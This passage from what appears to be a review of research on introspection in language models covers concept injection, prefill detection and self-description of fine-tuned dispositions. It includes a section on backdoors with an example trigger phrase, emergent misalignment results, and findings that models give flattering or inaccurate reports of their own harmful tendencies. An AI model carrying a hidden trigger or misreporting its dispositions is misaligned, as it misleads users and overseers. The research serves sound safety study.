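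The injection may instead have changed how the model read the sentence. A commenter in the discussion of Lindsey's paper suggested that the injection may have left the model less sure that the sentence had nothing to do with bread. "Bread" would then seem a reasonable reply even if the model worked out its answer afresh. Lindsey measured whether the model could still copy the sentence word for word, to make sure that the injection had not overwritten it. This check does not test whether the sentence's associations changed, so it does not fully exclude the commenter's explanation. Even on that explanation, the report would depend on altered activations, not only on the text.

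In a related experiment, Opus 4.1 was best at naming an injected word, while still copying the sentence, when the injection was about two-thirds of the way up the network. An injection at that depth did not make the model accept the inserted word as its own. If the model simply compared the inserted word with what it would have said, we might expect the same layer to work best for both tasks. Lindsey concludes that the two tasks use different mechanisms. Another possibility is that comparing a word with a prediction takes more steps than naming one, so the injection has to come earlier to leave enough layers for the comparison.

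Lindsey suggests that attention could make this comparison directly. The word in the reply would supply the query, and the earlier prediction the key. A good match would mark the word as intended, and a poor match would mark it as an accident. This is a proposal, and the experiment did not include a search for the components that would carry it out.

In *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, Shiller accepts that the model revisits its earlier processing, but doubts that this is introspection. A model that predicts human text also has to predict what follows odd words, because people who post gibberish often explain it afterwards, for example by saying that a cat walked on the keyboard. Storing its expectations about the text and checking later words against them would help it do this. The injected pattern might therefore mean "bread would fit here" and not "I intend to say bread". Shiller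 thinks a similar injection might make a base model treat gibberish in someone's Reddit comment as deliberate.

If Shiller is right, the experiment does not show metacognitive representation, the most demanding of Lindsey's criteria. The model's answer still meets the grounding and internality criteria, since it depends on a stored expectation. Expecting a word and intending it also differ little in the assistant's own replies, because the software picks the assistant's words from the model's predictions. An experimenter could test Shiller's explanation by putting "bread" in the user's message and asking whether the user meant it. If the same injection made the model say yes, the mechanism would apply to text in general, not only to the model's own replies.

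### Swapping the stored question

Asvin G. and Lindsey ran a different test on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model whose activations any researcher can change. They wrote eight pairs of requests with matching numbers of tokens. In each pair, one request left the topic open, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the other named one, such as haggis. Other pairs covered subjects such as sports, chemical elements and philosophers.

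The first step was to check whether the model tends to settle on a topic. In 50 replies to each open request, the assistant model's choices were more concentrated on a single topic than the base model's, and this held for all eight requests. It therefore makes sense to ask whether an inserted topic conflicts with the one the model was going to choose.

The researchers then told the model that there was a 50% chance that somebody else had written the beginning of its reply. It had to answer the request, analyse its answer for signs of this, and end with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled". The inserted openings, such as "Haggis is", came from the same model's replies to specific requests other than the one it was now answering.

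While a model generates text, the software usually stores the keys and values for each earlier token to avoid recomputing them. Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced the stored keys and values for the open request with those for the specific one. They could do this after the model had finished its answer, just before the analysis, so the answer and its own stored keys and values did not change.

| Reply to "Think of a food" | Verdict before the swap | Stored activations swapped in | Verdict after the swap |
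|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own choice of food | Not prefilled (correct) | Those for "Describe haggis" | Prefilled (false) |
| A reply with "Haggis is" inserted at the start | Prefilled (correct) | Those for "Describe haggis" | Not prefilled (false) |

The swap produced false "prefilled" verdicts in all eight topics, but the researchers tried it at several moments and counted a topic if it worked at any of them. Swapping at the first token of the reply worked in five topics.

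For the opposite effect, they used the five topics in which a short insertion reliably triggered detection: food, sport, chemical element, art form and technology. Before the swap, the model gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. Afterwards, it was 0.16 for the chemical element and below 0.01 for the other four.

The model's verdict depended on whether the swapped activations matched the topic of the reply. The same kind of swap made the model disown its own answer and accept an inserted one, so a general push towards one verdict can't explain these results.

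The swap has a weakness that the "bread" experiment mostly avoids. Later tokens read the user's request through those stored keys and values, so replacing all of them replaces the request as well as any plan. After the swap, the model may be judging the reply as an answer to "Describe haggis". It could then disown an answer about pizza and accept one about haggis because only the second fits that request, even if it had stored no plan. Asking the model to repeat the request after the swap would show how much of the original request it could still read.

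The verdicts before the swap are harder to explain in this way. Haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food", yet the model flagged it, so it must have used something besides whether the topic suited the request. That could have been a stored plan or the form of the opening. "Hockey is an" is an abrupt start to a reply about a sport of one's choice, whereas one of Llama's printed answers to an open request begins by announcing which concept it has chosen.

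Llama's own explanations do not settle this. In one transcript, it called an inserted reply "a bit more poetic than my usual tone", but the instructions had told it to look for unnatural phrasing and changes of style, so they had suggested this kind of reason. The swaps reversed the verdicts without changing the style of the words, so style alone cannot explain the verdicts.

### Greater confidence in its own text

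A model also reacts to its own text without being asked about it. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured this reaction by entropy, which indicates how uncertain a model is about the next token. If the model gives token v a probability pᵥ, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵥ log pᵥ

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that is certain of the next token has an entropy of 0. One that gives two tokens 50% each has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and one that gives them 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33.

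Llama's median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web text, which is equivalent to a choice between five or six equally likely tokens. This comparison alone proves little about self-recognition, because chat replies differ from web pages in many ways. The researchers therefore had five assistant models answer the same 20 questions and measured each model's entropy as it read all the answers. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers, so the result can't be explained by one model writing more predictable text than the others.

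The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion. The base version of Llama did not show it. In OLMo 3, it first appeared after training on sample dialogues, but only when the text was in the assistant's turn. Later stages of post-training extended it to text in the user's turn and to text with no turn markers.

When a model disowns words it did not write, one likely cause is their surprise, which is −log p for a token the model gives probability p. If a model gives token A 90% and token B 10%, the surprise is 0.11 nats for A and 2.30 for B. Sampling from these probabilities gives an average surprise of 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.33, which is the entropy. If another writer chooses B half the time, the average rises to 1.20. Text by someone else is therefore usually more surprising to a model than its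 own, though text by a writer who always chose A would be less surprising.

Asvin G. and Lindsey then added single tokens of varying surprise to a text and measured the entropy of the next prediction. The relative change was roughly

ΔH / H ≈ a(S − H) / H + β

where H is the entropy before the added token, S is the token's surprise, ΔH is the change in entropy, and a and β are fitted constants. A token more surprising than expected tends to raise the entropy, and a less surprising one tends to lower it. The constant a was similar for the base model and the assistant model. But β was strongly negative in the chat format and close to zero elsewhere, so in a chat the model grew more certain even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

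They also found directions in the activations that represent surprise. Pushing the activations towards higher surprise raised the entropy, and pushing them towards lower surprise reduced it, so these directions influence the model's confidence. The directions do not explain all of the effect, and the researchers say they do not know how surprise changes entropy.

An inserted topic also raises entropy. The assistant model had higher entropy over the next few hundred tokens when "Haggis is" followed the open request than when it followed the request for haggis, and this pattern held for all eight topics. The base model showed the opposite pattern, which suggests that the increase doesn't come simply from open requests inviting more varied text. The increase is some evidence that the inserted topic conflicted with one the assistant model had already selected.

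### Why the verdict uses another route

Two results from Asvin G. and Lindsey count against the hypothesis that a model says "prefilled" because it registered surprise while processing the insertion.

First, swapping the activations for the request just before the model analysed its reply could still reverse the verdict. By then, the model had already processed the inserted words, and any surprise it had registered was still stored in the activations for the reply. If the verdict had depended mainly on that surprise, the swap should have made little difference. The model instead seems to compare the request with the reply when it gives its verdict.

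In the second test, the researchers measured how the swap changed each layer's attention output. They split this change into two parts: the part along the directions they had found for surprise and entropy, and the remainder. Adding only the first part did not change the verdict, while adding only the remainder had the same effect as the full swap.

This shows that the swap does not reverse the verdict through those particular directions. Surprise might still contribute to a verdict, and the model might represent surprise in other ways that the researchers did not find. Still, the two tests agree, and together they make it unlikely that the model's stated verdict just describes its internal reaction.

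Asvin G. and Lindsey point out that the separation might also explain a disagreement in earlier work. Wataoka and colleagues found that models acting as judges prefer text that they find predictable, whoever wrote it. Ackerman and Panickssery found that predictability was a poor guide to what a small Llama model would say about authorship. Both findings could be right if preferences depend on the silent reaction and explicit answers come from a different process. If so, a model that denies that text was inserted may still have reacted to it.

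### Style and stored intentions

A model cannot always be relying mainly on stored intentions when it disowns text. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5's detection rate fell close to zero when the inserted passages imitated its style, even though they still argued for the option it had consistently rejected. If the model had reliably compared the passages with what it was going to say, imitating its style should have lowered the detection rate much less.

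The difference may come from the length of the reply. A single word such as "bread" has almost no style, so a model must rely mostly on whether the word was expected. Several sentences contain many clues about style, and a model's prediction of them is bound to be vaguer than its prediction of one word. The questions also differ, since one asks whether the model meant a word and the other whether somebody inserted text. Asvin G. and Lindsey suspect that models combine several strategies, including recognizing their style and checking stored intentions.

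The evidence for stored intentions also comes from a narrow range of cases. The swap experiment used eight pairs of simple requests and one model, which was well behind the leading ones when the paper appeared. It did not cover agents, whose context windows mix their own writing with files and search results. Opus 4.1 was more capable, but it too is now old, and outside researchers cannot alter its activations.

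An experimenter could combine the two lines of research by leaving a model's reply unaltered. Suppose a model that prefers tea writes a few sentences in favour of tea. The experimenter would inject a preference for coffee into the activations before the reply, check that the model could still repeat the question, and ask whether somebody had inserted the reply. If the model disowned the reply more often than after an unrelated injection, its answer would depend on a stored preference, even though the style was entirely its own and gave it no reason for suspicion.

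## Can a model describe a disposition that fine-tuning gave it?

A disposition is part of a model's weights, so it lasts much longer than a word the model was about to write, which matters only for a single reply. If a developer fine-tunes a model to prefer gambles, the model will still have that preference in conversations that never mention a gamble. Those conversations contain no sign of the preference, and no text written before the fine-tuning describes it. So if the fine-tuned model describes the preference correctly more often than an unaltered copy does, the difference must come from the changed weights. It is harder to determine how the weights produce the description.

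### Training on choices alone

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) introduced the standard experiment in *Tell me about yourself*. They fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, never on descriptions of it, and then asked the models about themselves. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known version in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. The training examples present a risky and a safe option in many invented situations, and the right answer is always the risky one but is never labelled as risky. Lindsey quotes a typical result, in which a model asked about its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries answered "Risk-seeking". In another version, models that had learned to write insecure code described their code as insecure.

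A third version uses a game called Make Me Say. The model learns to steer a conversation so that the user says a particular word, such as "ring", before the model does. Afterwards, the researchers ask the model which word it wants the user to say, or ask it to define the word without naming it.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated all three versions on open models with 9 to 32 billion parameters. With ordinary fine-tuning, the models gave the matching self-description in all answers about risk, 82% of answers about code, and about 70% of answers about the game.

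In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) suggest two explanations for such results. The model may have some access to its new tendency, or the training that made it take risks may also have made it call itself risk-seeking.

### A human trait with a new origin

Risk-seeking is a human trait, and people have written about it at length. People can also acquire a tendency without knowing where it came from, for example through conditioning or hypnosis. But no human author could have supplied the fact that this particular model now has this tendency, or that a few thousand training examples put it there.

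The experiments mostly test the first of these facts. In one question, Bozoukov and colleagues tell the model that its developers have trained it to choose between lotteries in a certain way, and ask it to name that way in one word. Because they supply the origin of the tendency, a model that had always preferred gambles could give the same answer. The answer is therefore no evidence that the model can tell whether its preference came from fine-tuning.

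Researchers also disagree about whether the first fact requires introspection. Lindsey holds that the models must be using privileged access to their own internals. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) defines introspection more narrowly, as access to facts that nobody could derive from the model's training data. Someone who read thousands of examples of risky choices would conclude that whoever made them liked risk, so by this definition the model's self-description need not be introspective.

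Models also draw conclusions of this kind about things other than themselves. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on distances and directions between "City 12345" and real cities, and it could sometimes work out, without introspection, that the code stood for Tokyo. A model fine-tuned to seek risk may learn that it is risk-seeking in much the same way, by inferring a fact about itself instead of about a city.

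### One direction for choices and descriptions

Bozoukov and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would produce the self-descriptions. They used low-rank adapters, a common way of fine-tuning open models. The original weight matrix W stays fixed, and training learns a small correction to it from two narrow matrices, A and B. For an input x, the adapted layer computes

h = Wx + (α/r) BAx

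where r is the rank of the adapter and α is a fixed scaling factor. If r is 1, A is a single row and B a single column. Ax is then just one number, so the adapter can only add more or less of the same column B. It pushes the activations along one direction.

A rank-1 adapter in one layer worked almost as well as far larger adapters in every layer. The researchers then removed the adapter and trained a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the original model's activations. The table shows how often the models' answers matched the trained behaviour.

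| Trained behaviour | Large adapters in all layers | Rank-1 adapter in one layer | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Make Me Say ("ring") | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Make Me Say ("spring") | 68% | 56% | 61% |

Wang and colleagues had already found something similar for risk in Gemma 3 12B. Their adapter changed the activations in nearly the same direction whether the model was reading a training example or a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. When they trained the model to be safe, the words most closely associated with that direction included "cautious", "lowering", several foreign words for reduction, and the apparently unrelated "clarinet".

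These results suggest that the model could describe its disposition correctly without examining its choices or preferences. Suppose the direction represents something like "risk". It would make the model more likely to choose the gamble when choosing between lotteries, and also more likely to say "risk" when asked to describe itself. One of the test questions, "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", is hardly different from the choices in the training set.

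*Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly reports that models trained only on behavioural choices typical of depression also used more negative language, even without a prompt that called for it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* suggests where such links between behaviour and language might come from. Pretraining text may already connect unsafe code with remarks about danger, so training on the code would also make the remarks more likely.

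Lindsey draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the work on steering vectors. If a vector alone can make a model report a propensity, then the report probably depends in part on the same kind of mechanism that lets models notice injected concepts. Both accounts predict that the vector will change the model's answer, so this result doesn't distinguish between them. A useful test would be to add the vector and ask the model about other people. If it also described its user and the average investor as risk-seeking, the vector would be affecting everything it wrote about risk, whereas a change only in its self-description would mean that the vector had some specific connection with the word "I".

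In other tests by Bozoukov and colleagues, the vectors for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated, and adding one while asking about the other behaviour produced matching answers only 10% to 22% of the time. The vectors therefore don't simply make a model report whatever fault it is asked about. But we would expect the same results if each vector biased the model's answers on that vector's topic.

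Even on the deflationary account, the self-description meets Lindsey's grounding requirement, because a different direction would have produced a different description, and the internality requirement, because the text contains no clue to the tendency. But as in Lindsey's "love" example, the model may not have represented the tendency as its own.

### Preferences chosen at random

A vector for "risk" can produce the word "risk", but there is no single word for caring three times as much about ceiling height as about floor area. Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could report preferences of this kind. They invented 100 agents, gave them names such as Macbeth and Thor, and assigned each a type of purchase. Macbeth was always choosing a condo and Thor a refrigerator. The options differed in five attributes, and each agent had a random weight between −100 and +100 for every attribute.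 The agent chose the option with the higher score

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where xᵢ is the option's value for attribute i on a common scale and wᵢ is the agent's weight for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that Macbeth's weight is −60 for ceiling height, +20 for floor area and zero for the rest. A large condo with high ceilings, at 0.8 for area and 0.9 for height, scores 16 − 54 = −38. A small one with low ceilings, at 0.3 and 0.2, scores 6 − 12 = −6, so Macbeth takes the small one.

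The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each agent. The training examples never stated the weights, meaning how heavily the agent weighed each attribute. The researchers then had each model make new choices and worked out from these which weights it was actually using. They also asked the model to imagine making a decision as the agent and to state how heavily it weighed each attribute. They asked this in separate conversations, so the model couldn't infer the weights from its earlier choices.

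The table gives the correlation between the weights the models stated and the weights behind their choices. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of weights followed the same pattern exactly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

| Stage of training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before it learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences from examples | 0.54 | 0.50 |
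| After further training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half of the agents and tested them on the other half. The correlation between the stated and real weights rose from 0.54 to 0.74, so the stated weights accounted for about 55% of the variation in the real ones, up from about 29%. The best comparable result for people is a correlation of about 0.80.

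The original models' scores show that the answers could not have come from common sense. One direction is also unlikely to explain everything, because the models had to learn 500 unrelated numbers. Singh and colleagues call the experiment "the most carefully controlled positive result in this literature".

This still doesn't show that the models observe themselves deciding. Singh and colleagues point out that fine-tuning may have stored facts about the preferences, which the model later looks up. Plunkett and colleagues accept this possibility and do not claim to have shown introspection. Using named agents makes this explanation more plausible. A model that has learned "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings" could use this one fact both to choose for Macbeth and to describe his taste. The report would be accurate, but it would reflect something more like knowledge of a character than self-knowledge.

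Training in self-report also improved the models' reports about 100 new agents whose preferences they had not been fine-tuned on. The correlation between the weights the models stated and those implied by their choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. These figures are weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the models choose for a new agent using ordinary ideas about what such a person would like, and they could use the same ideas to state the weights.

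### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues tested self-knowledge by asking models to predict properties of their own answers, such as the second character of the answer they would give to a certain prompt. For the prompt "Near the summits of Mount", a model that would continue with "Fuji" should answer "u". The models had to reply without writing out the continuation first.

Models predicted their own behaviour poorly before training, so the researchers fine-tuned each one on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They then trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour and compared the two on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and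 Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Superior ability can't explain these results, because each model predicted itself better than the other model did. GPT-4o also stopped improving at predicting Llama after about 10,000 examples.

The models also had some information about their less likely answers. If a model would name a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, it should give "a" as the second character 70% of the time. Training Llama on its own behaviour reduced its average error in these proportions from 23.0 to 8.7, while training it on another model's behaviour reduced the error only to 21.3. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, so they did not directly supply the proportions.

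Binder and colleagues think that the models succeed by self-simulation. In their account, the model starts to work out its answer as usual, then outputs the second character instead of the whole word. Shiller gave the same common-cause explanation for self-prediction. It also fits the models' failure to predict the length of a long reply or the name of the main character in a story they would write, because a network can compute the word "Fuji" in a single pass but not a whole story.

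The method also gave models no advantage on a question more clearly about a disposition. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would abandon an answer under pressure from the user, but GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting this about Llama. When the researchers tested the trained models on the Situational Awareness Dataset, the models improved only at predicting tokens, a task that closely resembles their training.

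### Is a model just similar to itself?

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* raises the further objection that a model may predict itself best simply because no other model is as similar to it. Models with similar training tend to answer alike, including on questions about each other. GPT-4o and Llama differ in so many ways that Binder and colleagues' comparison cannot rule out this explanation.

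The paper compares model A's stated preferences with model B's probabilities for every pair of 21 open models, including each model paired with itself. If models have special access to their own probabilities, the agreement should be greater when A and B are the same model than their similarity alone would predict. The paper found no such increase for grammar judgements or word prediction. The most similar pairs of different models were versions of the same OLMo 2 model trained from different random starting weights.

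Comparing nearly identical models is a strict control, but it limits what the test can detect. If two models assign almost the same probabilities, a model that reported its own perfectly would match both sets about equally well. The negative result is more informative for pairs that differ more, such as models of different sizes from the same family. In those pairs too, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than the similarity between the two models predicted.

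Binder and colleagues' experiment on changed behaviour partly answers this question. They took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed some of its answers to other prompts. They gave it no new training in self-prediction. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The old and new versions are closely related, and the predictions shifted with the behaviour.

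Plunkett and colleagues' original models are also closely related to the fine-tuned ones, but their stated weights had almost no relation to the fine-tuned models' preferences. A second copy that had learned different random weights would be an even better control.

Naphade and colleagues found an advantage for self-prediction without special training, but they compared different models rather than nearly identical ones. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to answer 500 ordinary questions with arbitrary labels. When they asked the model what its first word would be, it gave the labels it had learned, although the fine-tuning had included no questions of that kind. This supports the idea that a model that learns a behaviour can also learn to predict it without separate training.

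The similarity objection is therefore a good argument against the claim that models have a special faculty for examining themselves, but a weaker one against the claim that their predictions track their behaviour. If a model predicts its answer by starting to produce it, the prediction will be right because the same model produces both, and it will change when the model's behaviour does.

### Backdoors

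A backdoor is a disposition that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. A model learns to say that the capital of Peru is Lima even if the user suggests Quito. But in some of its training examples, the question begins with "Quartz ledger:" and the answer agrees with whatever the user suggested. After training, the model agrees with the wrong suggestion nearly every time the phrase is present, and answers as accurately as before when it is absent. A tester would have to guess the phrase to discover the backdoor.

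Betley and colleagues trained models to take risks when a trigger was present and to play safe otherwise, then asked them whether they had a backdoor. A backdoor is a much better candidate for a machine-specific state than a taste for risk, though a human response to a hypnotist's cue word is distantly similar. A correct report of a backdoor is also harder to explain by a single direction in the model's activations biasing the answer, because neither "risky" nor "safe" is the right answer. The model has to report that its behaviour depends on something that is missing from the conversation.

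According to Wang and colleagues, Betley and colleagues' models had some success at describing dispositions that fine-tuning gave them, but Gemma 3 12B did not. It learned a backdoor almost perfectly, taking risks and playing safe at the right times in new examples. Yet its answers about whether it had a backdoor were less accurate than before fine-tuning. A model can therefore have such a disposition without being able to report it.

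Wang and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that a constant steering vector could produce the backdoor. They added the same vector to the last token whether or not the trigger was present, and the model still took risks only when it was. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes the last token's attention query so that it matches the trigger's keys. The last token would then receive information that favours risk only when the trigger is present. A mechanism like this would not require the model to represent the fact that it has a backdoor.

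When a fine-tuned model answers "yes" to the question about backdoors, the best control is a copy of the model fine-tuned on the same phrases and choices, but with the phrases placed at random so that they don't predict the choice. Without this comparison, researchers can't rule out that the model may be answering "yes" merely because its fine-tuning data contained odd phrases or inconsistent behaviour.

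It is harder for a model to name its trigger than to report that it has one. Fine-tuning teaches the model what to do after it reads the trigger "Quartz ledger:", but gives it little practice at producing that phrase when someone asks what would change its behaviour. As the title of *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* indicates, an investigator can recover the trigger by studying the weights. But a model doesn't receive its weights as input, so it may not have access to that information.

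*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) tries to train this ability with reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers. Its prompt explains what a trigger is, puts the model in "self-inspection mode", shows it a request that it ought to refuse, and asks it to propose phrases that might make it comply. A correct proposal would be a very specific self-report that is hard to produce by luck. However, the model might arrive at it through a learned search for suspicious phrases rather than from standing knowledge of the backdoor.

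### When the disposition changes

If a self-description tracks a disposition, it should change when further training alters the disposition. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested this with three sizes of GPT-4.1. They used emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model harmful much more generally. They trained some models on wrong answers to trivia questions and others on insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code.

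They scored each model from 0 to 1 on its harmful behaviour, on the intentions it stated in hypothetical situations, and on how harmful it judged itself to be. The table gives averages over the three sizes. Before any of this training, harmful behaviour averaged 0.07 and stated harmful intentions were zero.

| Latest training | Harmful behaviour | Stated harmful intentions | Self-assessed harmfulness |
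|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Then secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

All three measures rose and fell together, and across 15 models the rank correlation between harmful behaviour and self-assessment was 0.79. But after the second round of trivia training, more than half of the increase in harmful behaviour remained, while stated harmful intentions had almost disappeared. This gap came mainly from the two smaller models, whose self-reports made the retraining look more successful than it was. The full-sized model's harmful behaviour fell from 0.80 to 0.18.

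The trivia models' self-reports also have a simple alternative explanation. A model trained to answer questions wrongly might call itself evil because it treats "good" as the correct answer and avoids it. Retraining it on correct answers would then make it call itself good again, whether or not its behaviour elsewhere changed. This explanation fits less well for the models trained on insecure code, whose self-assessments changed less. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned to describe themselves as misaligned without introspection.

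Models seem even worse at describing the dispositions they have without special fine-tuning. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared the self-descriptions of 12 models, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, with their measured behaviour in nine evaluations. In one, a model had to estimate how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure in each of several academic subjects. Across all the evaluations, the average correlation between the models' estimates and their behaviour was 0.04.

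Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. The correlation was higher, at 0.28, when the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you". Other models' answers about themselves predicted a given model's behaviour even better, with a correlation of 0.35. The models were apparently describing AI assistants in general. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering, lowering the estimates of harmful behaviour by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

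These results need not contradict the success of the models that called themselves risk-seeking, because the tasks are very different. Fine-tuning on risky choices creates a strong, uniform tendency that a single word can describe. Blandfort and Pawar asked for a pattern of rates across many situations. They suggest that a network computes a particular answer in a single pass, so a report can use it, but never computes how often it would give that answer across hundreds of conversations. Plunkett and colleagues' results fit this suggestion, because the weight a model gives an attribute affects each choice, and the researchers asked for that weight while the model was imagining a choice.

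Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach four models about their own dispositions by fine-tuning them on records of their behaviour. The models improved at the kinds of prediction they were trained on, but the fine-tuning also changed their behaviour, so their self-descriptions partly described how they had behaved before it.

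## Can a model notice that its activations have been altered?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but an experimenter can also change its activations during a single answer by adding numbers to a layer. No human author has experienced this, although some psychiatric patients describe thoughts that seem to come from somebody else. Altered activations suit the argument from machine-specific states unusually well, because the conversation can read the same whether or not the activations were changed.

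### One trial of concept injection

The usual method is concept injection, the technique that made Claude Opus 4.1 accept "bread" as a word it had meant to say. The pattern for "bread" that Lindsey used there is a concept vector, a list of numbers that represents a concept. During a trial, the software replaces the activations h at one layer with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the concept vector and α is the strength of the injection. If α is too low, the model usually notices nothing. If it is too high, the model rambles about bread or writes garbled text.

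At the start of a trial, the prompt introduces a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so half the time. The model's reply is prefilled as "Ok." The researcher then announces the first trial and asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. The injection begins just before this question and continues until the model has finished answering. Control trials use the same text without an injection.

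Without an injection, Opus 4.1 answered that it detected nothing. When Lindsey injected the concept "dust", it first reported "something unusual" and then named dust. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect an injected thought and identified the right concept.

The model also had to make the claim no later than its first mention of the concept. This rule protects internality, because a model that has just written "amphitheaters" for no reason can tell from its own text that something is wrong. Opus 4.1 once did this. It denied any injected thought, mentioned its "typical amphitheaters" and then changed its mind. In another failure, with "ocean" injected, it wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

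A push towards "bread" could by itself make the model name bread, as in Lindsey's "love" example. The model's claim to have detected an injection is more interesting, because a bread pattern has no obvious connection with the idea of having received one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) credits this point to Morris and Plunkett, who use the term "causal bypassing" for cases where an intervention produces a correct report without going through the state that the report describes.

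### Opus 4.1's successes and failures

Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected concepts about two-thirds of the way up the network at the best strength. It made no false claims in 100 control trials, so its false positive rate is probably below 3%, and it is probably at least 7 times as likely to claim an injection when there is one as when there is not. The 20% is the best result from many combinations of layer and strength, each tested on 50 trials, so it may be somewhat too high.

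The model did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It detected random patterns only when they were considerably stronger, and even then it detected only 9 out of 100.

Lindsey also tested two simpler explanations. The first was that an injection might make the model say "yes" to any question. Lindsey repeated the injections while asking questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and the model did not say "yes" more often. The second was that an injection might make the model likely to mention a concept, and claiming a detection was the easiest way to bring it up. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt so that the model would talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The success rate was still 18%.

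The result depended much more on whether the prompt mentioned injections. When Lindsey simply asked, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one. Only 2 of the 50 answers with an injection suggested awareness of the injected concept. In one, the concept was "memories" and the model described "different textures of remembering". Macar and colleagues similarly found that two open models made more false claims and fewer correct ones when the prompt didn't mention injections.

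### Noticing a change and naming it

Lindsey's success rate combines noticing an injection with naming the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts and measured the two separately. Neither model falsely claimed an injected thought in control trials, though there were only 30 of these for Qwen3-235B and 50 for Llama 3.1 405B. At its best layer, Llama claimed an injected thought in 31.7% of its coherent answers and named the right concept in 12.9%. Qwen's best rates, at different layers, were 53.9% for claims and 13.9% for correct names.

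When Qwen named the wrong concept, it usually named "apple", which made up 3,542 of its 4,733 wrong answers (74.8%). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Without any injection, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word. Qwen seems to have detected something, had to name it, and confabulated by giving a stock example of a word. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is "content-agnostic", meaning that the models can detect that something is unusual but cannot identify what it is.

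One part of their argument is weaker than it looks. They reason that a model with some access to the injected concept would make wrong guesses related to it. But their grader accepted any related word as correct, such as "hamburger" when the concept was food, so the wrong guesses were bound to be unrelated. The better evidence is that so many of the wrong guesses were "apple", and that the models did so poorly even with this lenient grading.

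Lederman and Mahowald also found ways to change naming more than detection. When they replaced the model's "Ok." with the injected concept, such as an unexplained "Bread.", Qwen's rate of correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and its rate of claiming detection by up to 11.4. When they stopped the injection before the answer began, detection hardly changed. Qwen mentioned the concept much less often if they had injected it in the later layers, but about as often as before if they had used the early ones. Continued injection therefore explains some of the correct names but not all.

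The timing of the answers supports the same conclusion. Wrong names appeared about 12 words into Qwen's answers, while correct names appeared after about 15 words for injections at the earliest layer tested and 43 for injections at the latest. If the model recognized the concept as soon as it noticed the injection, the correct name would not be expected to take longer to appear than a wrong one such as "apple".

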